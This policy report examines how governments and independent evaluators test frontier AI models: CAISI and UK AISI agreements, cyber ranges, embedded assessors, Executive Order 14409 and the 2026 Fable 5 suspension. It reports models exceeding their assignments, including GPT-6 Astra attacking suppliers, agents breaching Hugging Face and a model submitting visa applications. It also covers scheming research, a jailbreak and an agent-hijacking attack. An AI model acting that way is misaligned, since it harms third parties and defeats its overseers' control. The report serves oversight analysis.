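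The Congressional Research Service warned that government testing could attract attackers by gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems, whatever confidentiality Executive Order 14409 promises. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about how they design and train their models. The answers could include insights of the kind RAND considers harder to protect than weights, so an agency has to vet the people who hear them even if it never holds a copy of the model.

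## How do governments and independent evaluators test models by agreement?

In a voluntary test, a developer lets outsiders examine a model on terms both sides have negotiated. The main government testers are the US CAISI and the UK AISI. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work, as do companies such as Irregular. All of them need access that only the developer can give. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess, with no uniform rules to correct it.

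### A test from start to finish

The developer chooses its testers and decides which models the agreement covers. The tester needs to settle the terms well before a release, because the developer has little time to negotiate in the last few weeks before launch. Confidentiality clauses are especially important. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar evaluation firms from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

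Next, the two sides choose which risks to examine. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work. It let the outside teams use their own methods, but a developer still chooses which questions to invite. Testers need room to follow up on surprises, such as a model attacking something nobody told it to attack during a test of its hacking ability.

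The type of access testers have determines what they can learn. Many tests use a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some or all of its safeguards removed.

| Access | What the tester can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model as customers get it | Whether the safeguards work | What the model could do for someone who got past them |
| A reduced-safeguard model | What the model is able to do | How hard the safeguards are to beat |
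| The weights | How the model works internally, and how easily someone could retrain it to stop refusing | How the developer trained the model and uses it |
| Internal documents, records and staff | Whether the developer's own tests and monitoring are sound | Whatever the developer leaves out |

A tester often needs more than one of these. For example, a tester with only a reduced-safeguard model cannot tell how much protection the public version has.

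The developer also decides when access begins and often when it ends. Testing an early version of a model leaves time to fix problems, but the final version may behave differently. OpenAI gave outside assessors both an early version and the final version of o3, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

Long tests quickly use up the available testing time. In one UK AISI test, GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours for a single successful run. A tester running one copy of that test at a time could finish only three such runs in a week. Running several copies at once would help, but the tester would need more computing power and a high enough rate limit from the developer.

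CAISI's July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, shows why the extra time matters. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI understand how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released product. It found two unknown security flaws but at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. The full attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. If the test had ended sooner, CAISI might have reported that the flaws were harmless.

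The tester then reports its findings, and the developer decides how to respond. OpenAI described rapid exchanges with both governments' testers to fix flaws of this kind, but this is the company's own account of cooperation that went well, and it chose the examples. The tester needs access to the repaired model to check that the fix works.

Faults in a model's behaviour are harder to repair than faults in software. If a model tends to exceed its instructions, the developer may have to retrain it, watch it more closely or delay the release, and none of these is certain to work. If evaluators report the problem the day before launch, the developer has little time to do anything except delay the release.

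Publication is usually the last step. Before then, the developer may ask for time to fix a flaw and may remove trade secrets or details that would help attackers. The tester still needs to be able to publish its conclusions and explain what it could not check.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

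The agreements cover tests before and after release as well as joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

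The agreements also allow tests in classified environments. This presumably lets specialists ask questions that would themselves reveal secrets, such as details of weapons design. The agreements predate Executive Order 14409, under which the National Security Agency has its own classified benchmark.

Much less is public about the results. When NIST announced in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, it did not list the models or what CAISI had found. NIST also did not disclose how long CAISI gets with each model, whether it ever receives the weights, or who decides what it may publish. Outsiders cannot tell how many major releases CAISI examined beforehand, because it may have tested some models several times, or whether any developer changed its plans because of an evaluation.

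CAISI has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A list of tasks a model can do without safeguards could help criminals, and a developer would hesitate to hand over an unreleased model if its rivals could read about it. But neither reason applies to basic facts such as how many days CAISI had to test the model or whether it tested the final version.

Some results are public, including those from a joint test by CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its cyber capabilities trailed those of the leading US closed models. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment came out between those dates, before the planned release of the weights, which could not be undone. CAISI probably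 finds it easier to publish results about a Chinese company than about an American one that could stop cooperating.

### UK AISI's cyber ranges

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023. AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years of research. It works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft by agreement. It measures what models can do, tries to break their safeguards, and tests the monitors that companies use to watch models internally.

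UK AISI's best-known tests are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into. A range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, in which each step depends on the last, whereas a quiz can test only what the model knows about hacking. In its early ranges, UK AISI planted a series of weaknesses for the model to find. These ranges had no defenders, and UK AISI did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

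In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a test on a small and weakly defended network, in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones. A later version of the model completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts, but chance could easily explain the difference with so few attempts.

UK AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range that it expected no model released in 2026 to solve, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for ordinary business, network management and research. Its protections include encrypted traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that monitors each machine for attacks. UK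 AISI did not deliberately build in a route through it. The model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research area.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168 per run, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

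Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats. The models had no cyber safeguards. Some Windows security features were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on.

A configuration error also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The results therefore show more about how well the models can take over a network from inside than about whether they could get in. The error alone is unlikely to explain their success, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. UK AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

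The lack of defenders is probably the test's most important limitation. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours, which would give an alert security team a long time to notice an intruder. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test did not show that a model could evade such a team, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The lack of defenders matters less for an organisation with no staff watching its network overnight.

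Other limits may have made the models look weaker than they are. UK AISI said that better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could improve the models' results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

UK AISI also studies what models do without permission. On 28 September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers outside its assignment more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Unlike Zero Energy, which measured whether a model could do what testers asked, these simulations measured whether it would stay within its instructions.

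UK AISI's own incident with Mythos 5 showed that the risk extends beyond simulations. The institute followed its incident report with an update on its security changes on 1 October and an analysis of the model's behaviour on 23 October, describing its mistakes in more detail than most developers have described theirs.

UK AISI published all of these results on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models after customers had begun to receive them.

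| Model | Result | When UK AISI published it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, two versions | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 | After the limited release on 7 April |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacked targets outside its assignment more often than earlier models | 25 days after the rollout began |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved Zero Energy in every completed run | 89 days after the rollout began |
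| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved Zero Energy in every run | 14 days after release |

A developer can learn of test results well before they are published. When OpenAI released Astra, Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* could already describe how the model had exceeded its assignment in independent tests, so OpenAI had some warning before the release. But customers and the organisations that Astra might attack had to wait almost four weeks for the institute's own report. Testers can publish sooner. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* appeared in early September and reported average success on one of its cyber benchmarks of 59% for Astra, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

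### METR and Apollo Research

METR and Apollo Research mainly study whether developers could lose control of their models. Apollo and OpenAI have worked together on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their research tested training meant to prevent it and found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing or watching them.

METR took a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessing each participating company rather than testing one model before its release. The companies provided METR with their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. Such an assessment can reveal dangers in models that a company never plans to sell. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

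METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public version. This arrangement probably made them more willing to share information, but it also allowed them to keep damaging evidence out of the public version, even if METR was free to draw its own conclusions.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach showed that a short visit limits what evaluators can do, even with access to many records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had six days on site, after OpenAI at first offered them two. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' work was often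 wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can follow a model through training and internal use. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised "employee-like access" at his company.

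Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should not have significant other business with the company it assesses. Faculty may still do good work, but Accenture could lose its other business with Anthropic, as well as the evaluation contract, if its findings damaged Anthropic. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

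When Anthropic named Faculty, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. On 5 October both developers were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

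One proposal in the talks would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would help protect trade secrets, but because few organisations can do such evaluations, some developers may have to wait or choose less experienced evaluators.

OpenAI also faced questions in October about how freely its staff could talk to evaluators, after it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputed this. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an evaluator without permission.

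### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and training snapshots, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
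| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well its monitors work | Samples of model snapshots, training records and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected internal tests and safety case documents |
| Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally | Training runs and unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

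METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire acts more like a contractor than an auditor, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some.

Of the evaluation teams with published terms, Apollo Research's is the largest. Its six members will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that training rewards models for undermining their developer's control, that models undermine it in tests or internal use, and that monitors would miss the reasoning behind this behavior.

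OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not just because it is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

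According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo plans to publish two reports, and it can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records are missing, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined but cannot publish the claim itself. The rule prevents Apollo from spreading mistaken rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the most sensitive evidence.

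Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI began in early December, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish a record of what OpenAI granted or refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

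Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction covers the kind of unreleased model that carried out most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's most serious known incident. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the public may learn nothing about a dangerous internal model unless OpenAI releases it or something goes wrong.

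All of this falls short of the access that Altman promised. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might reveal worries that staff had not put into a formal report.

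OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge. Both points seem fair. The assessors can examine training records and internal tests that outsiders rarely see, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. If that does not happen, the pilots will look more like a substitute for the pledge than a first step towards it.

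### What a useful agreement contains

Six terms largely determine whether a voluntary test can affect a release and inform the public.

| Term | What the agreement should provide |
|---|---|
| Early access | A nearly finished model while the developer can still change its plans, followed by the final version |
| Depth | A reduced-safeguard model, its written reasoning and the records behind the developer's own tests |
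| Time | Enough days to repeat long tests and follow up on surprises, with an extension if the developer supplies the model late |
| Freedom to publish | Control over conclusions, including those about internal models, and the right to disclose what the developer removed |
| Protection for testers | A promise not to sue testers for good-faith work or punish employees who speak to them |
| Duty to answer | A written reply to every serious finding before release |

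Legal protection is most important for researchers who have no contract with the developer, because trying to break a model's safeguards may violate the developer's terms of use. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for this protection, known as a safe harbour, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). OpenAI already offered one for security research. In a 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, the company promised not to take legal action over accidental violations made in good faith.

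In return, researchers had to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, so a researcher who found a flaw in GPT-6 Astra on the first day might not have been able to publish it until the model had been replaced. A shorter limit for flaws the developer has already fixed would reduce this problem.

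Of all the terms, developers have the least reason to offer a duty to respond to a tester's findings. Transluce can take disputes about access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, but the terms it listed don't oblige OpenAI to respond to its findings. Such a duty would have required OpenAI to explain in writing, before releasing Astra, what it had done about the model's unauthorised attacks in testing or why it accepted the remaining risk. OpenAI would still have decided whether to release the model, but the tester could have checked the explanation against its own evidence.

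## What have US developers agreed with the White House, and how voluntary is it?

CAISI tests models under separate agreements with each developer. In 2026 the White House added two broader arrangements. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government early access to some models. An accord of 29 September commits six companies to internal controls and outside audits. Both are formally voluntary, but ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Developers may consider that example when deciding whether to refuse a government request.

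### Section 3 of the order

Most of the order is about defending computer systems, but Section 3 deals with model releases. The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a test and a framework for developers. Much of the work falls to the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, and to CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

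Clause (a) requires officials to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The order gives no score or example for the threshold. Officials can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is over the threshold without learning by how much.

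The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others, but does not need their agreement. A designation only identifies a model that the government would like to examine early, and does not oblige the developer to do anything.

Under clause (b), developers can use the framework to ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The order gives officials no way to make a company ask, so they may have to wait until a model is on sale to examine it.

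Second, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Two days would also fit that wording. The period ends with the release to partners, so it is unclear what happens if a developer skips that stage and releases the model directly to the public. The order also does not specify what should happen if the testers find something dangerous. They can warn the developer, but nothing in section 3 lets them stop the release.

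The government must protect the developer's secrets during this period, including against insiders. But under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States. If an agency leaked a model, the developer could not rely on the order in court and would need a separate contract or another law.

Third, the developer and the government can work together to choose the trusted partners. The order sets no criteria for choosing them and does not specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree. One clue to who might qualify is an earlier section that directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

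Clause (c), the bar on licensing, states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but the clause does not stop them from using a different law, and section 5 preserves all the powers that agencies already have.

Developers have some reasons to take part anyway. The Congressional Research Service expects closer security cooperation for companies that do. It also describes a memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order, which directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An early government review may therefore also be a step towards selling to those agencies.

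### The unpublished framework

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with a model instead of 30. A tester repeating UK AISI's 42.6-hour test of GPT-6 Astra, one run at a time, could finish 16 runs in 30 days and 50 in 90.

But a longer review also delays defenders. If an open-weight equivalent appears 120 days after the review begins, a 90-day review would cut the trusted partners' head start from 90 days to 30. Defenders cannot recover that time, whereas testers can partly make up for a shorter review by running several copies of the model at once. The shorter window therefore seems sensible if the developer supplies enough computing power and a nearly finished model on the first day.

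That summer, developers publicly asked mainly for predictability. The government had just disrupted a launch by OpenAI and another by Anthropic. OpenAI wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called for a durable, transparent process and for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

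Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued over it. Some companies commented on a draft, so they know more about the rules than the public does, and probably more than smaller developers that may one day have to follow them.

As with CAISI's results, secrecy protects developers' confidential information and keeps useful details from attackers. A published benchmark would also let a developer train its model on the test questions, or keep a model just below the threshold to avoid review.

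These reasons apply to the benchmark and to each model's results, but much less to the procedure. Clause (a) requires the benchmark to be classified, while clause (b), which creates the framework, has no such requirement. Officials could, without helping any attacker, publish how a developer applies, how long each step takes, who chooses the partners and what happens to a company that declines. If the framework is voluntary, publishing the terms for companies that decline would be the easiest way to prove it.

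### Who checks the NSA?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. If the standard were too easy to meet, the government might ask for early access to models that pose little danger. If it were too hard, a dangerous model could reach customers without a review.

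The order's wording gives the NSA slightly less power than this suggests. Three departments jointly develop the benchmark, and it is unclear whether the "determination" left to the NSA director concerns the threshold, individual models or both. Still, the people the director must consult are all government officials, mostly in security roles, and none is responsible for checking the result independently.

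Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a security centre run by MITRE, as outside assessors. These nonprofit institutions work mainly for the government and already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances, and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

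This would remove one conflict of interest but leave another. A research centre that depends on Pentagon contracts can easily criticise a developer, but may be more reluctant to tell the NSA that its benchmark is poor. Including an assessor with a different funder, such as CAISI, would help. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the extra step would take time and resources. Since each model can be assessed for at most 30 days, the assessors would do best to examine the benchmark itself in advance.

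Liu's second proposal is for NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A regional water company could use them to see whether it qualified and what it needed to improve. The criteria would not settle every case, because far more organisations may qualify than a developer is willing to serve. But an organisation that officials rejected could at least compare the decision with a published rule.

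Published criteria would also protect the government from suspicions of favouritism. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether officials chose for security or political reasons. Early access can give a security company an advantage over its competitors, and the administration has had disputes with at least one of the developers involved. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic was still in a legal and regulatory battle with the government in late June.

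### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order's legal basis was export control, which governs which goods and technologies can go to foreigners. These controls can treat giving a foreign national access to a technology within the United States as an export. Anthropic said in its statement only that the government cited "national security authorities",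 without naming a statute. The National Law Review article describes the order as the first known use of export control powers against a particular frontier model.

The export order applied only to foreigners, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

A possible jailbreak prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the government's concern. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, officials had described the method only verbally,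 as asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

Anthropic later tested how much the jailbreak had added. It found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers with the Amazon report could check it because customers already had access to the models. If the result is right, the order denied attackers almost nothing they did not already have.

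The government's decision is easier to defend given what it knew that Friday. Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards kept them from the public. Officials could not rule out that whoever had found one way past the safeguards would soon find a more serious one. In the worst case, waiting two weeks for an answer could have been harmful.

This argument supports a quick pause, but not the form the order took. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, and the person best able to fix it might be a foreign engineer at Anthropic. Anthropic also warned that withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". That seems right if the government applied the same standard to every developer, since none has shown that its safeguards cannot be bypassed.

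Anthropic had also cooperated before the launch. The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic said no one had found a universal jailbreak. Letting the government test the model did not prevent the sudden order, which came three days after the release.

### How the suspension ended

The government first relaxed its restrictions on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was satisfied with the safeguards, according to CNBC, as cited in IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out of Claude*. The more powerful version returned before the public one because Anthropic could limit access to users whom both the company and the government trusted.

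On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls and told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to export either model. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote in his letter that the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

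Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests in ordinary programming, so the model was slightly less useful when customers regained access. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they thought this of the old safeguards, the government's own testers seem to have had less doubt about Fable 5 than the order implied.

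Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer than Lutnick's. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company promised the government earlier access to the models and their safeguards, with technical staff to help the testers. It also promised computing power for government research, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and copies of its threat reports before publication. It described these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals.

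Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic made the commitments in exchange for the end of the licence requirement. The company was in a poor position to refuse while it could not sell its best product. It might have offered much of this anyway, since it had worked with the government on tests for almost two years and has often called for more oversight.

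The dispute also showed that governments and developers had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
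- How easily can other people find the method?

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon method would score low on the first question. A scale like this could help officials decide when to act, but if the companies wrote it alone, they might set the threshold for action too high.

### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

On the day the government partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company had shown officials the models and its plans beforehand. It gave access to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the government, but did not publish them.

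Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI's public statement described a limited release and shared information. But chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Altman's comment on X fits what he told staff better than it fits the public statement. He wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

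OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and expected GPT-5.6 Sol to be more widely available within weeks. It said this level of government involvement should not become permanent, because it would keep the model from businesses, security professionals and foreign partners who could benefit. The model later reached ordinary customers.

OpenAI cited no law that required it to agree. But its largest American rival had lost access to its own best models two weeks earlier, and both companies had filed confidentially to go public. A sudden export order would have been very expensive for OpenAI at that point, so the company had reason to consider the possibility even if officials never threatened one.

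The order's framework cannot explain these events, because officials had until 1 August to finish it. In June, the government and the developers were still making arrangements as they went.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers how the companies supervise themselves, whereas the June order covers the government's access to models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

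The Associated Press reported that Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". Critics think this leaves too much to the companies. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, said models are becoming harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. Her argument is strongest for work that models do inside a company, where outsiders are unlikely to notice problems the company misses.

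The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is responsible for the accord. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run its working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

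The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at that first meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited.

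After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, the task force's leaders warned the companies that late reports, inadequate repairs and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". They did not announce a penalty.

On 3 December, officials met the six companies and set dates for parts of the accord. SpaceX represented xAI's business, which now operates as SpaceXAI. CNA (2026) quotes the main terms from the White House statement.

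| Deadline | What each company is supposed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

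The controls address a real problem. Models gained unexpected access to other systems when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and when Anthropic's models attacked three organisations during tests. A company that monitors for such access could catch this behaviour in unreleased models, which the June order hardly covers.

The deadlines are ambitious, but companies have to provide little evidence that the controls work. Companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, and that deadline falls a month before the minimum standards are due. The board committee is supposed to meet by the date the standards are due. It can check that a company has written them, but will have had almost no time to see whether staff follow them or whether they stop a model.

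Under the statement, each company also hires its own auditor. CNA's report mentions no rule on which auditors qualify, what they must see or whether they can publish, and no penalty for a company that misses a date. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". A company that ignored it would embarrass itself and the president, which may be enough to make it hire an auditor by New Year but is less likely to make it give that auditor damaging evidence that nobody else knows about.

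### Does the administration already approve releases?

Hashim and colleagues wrote in their newsletter that Schiff's licensing bill formalises the administration's current approach. They made the claim in a parenthesis and gave no examples, but the events of June partly support it.

| Model | What the government did | Legal force | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Barred foreign nationals three days after release | Binding order | All customers lost access for 19 days |
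| Mythos 5 | Barred foreign nationals, then let some US organisations return | Binding order | Selected US organisations waited 14 days, others longer |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch | Request | Only a small group of vetted partners had access at first |

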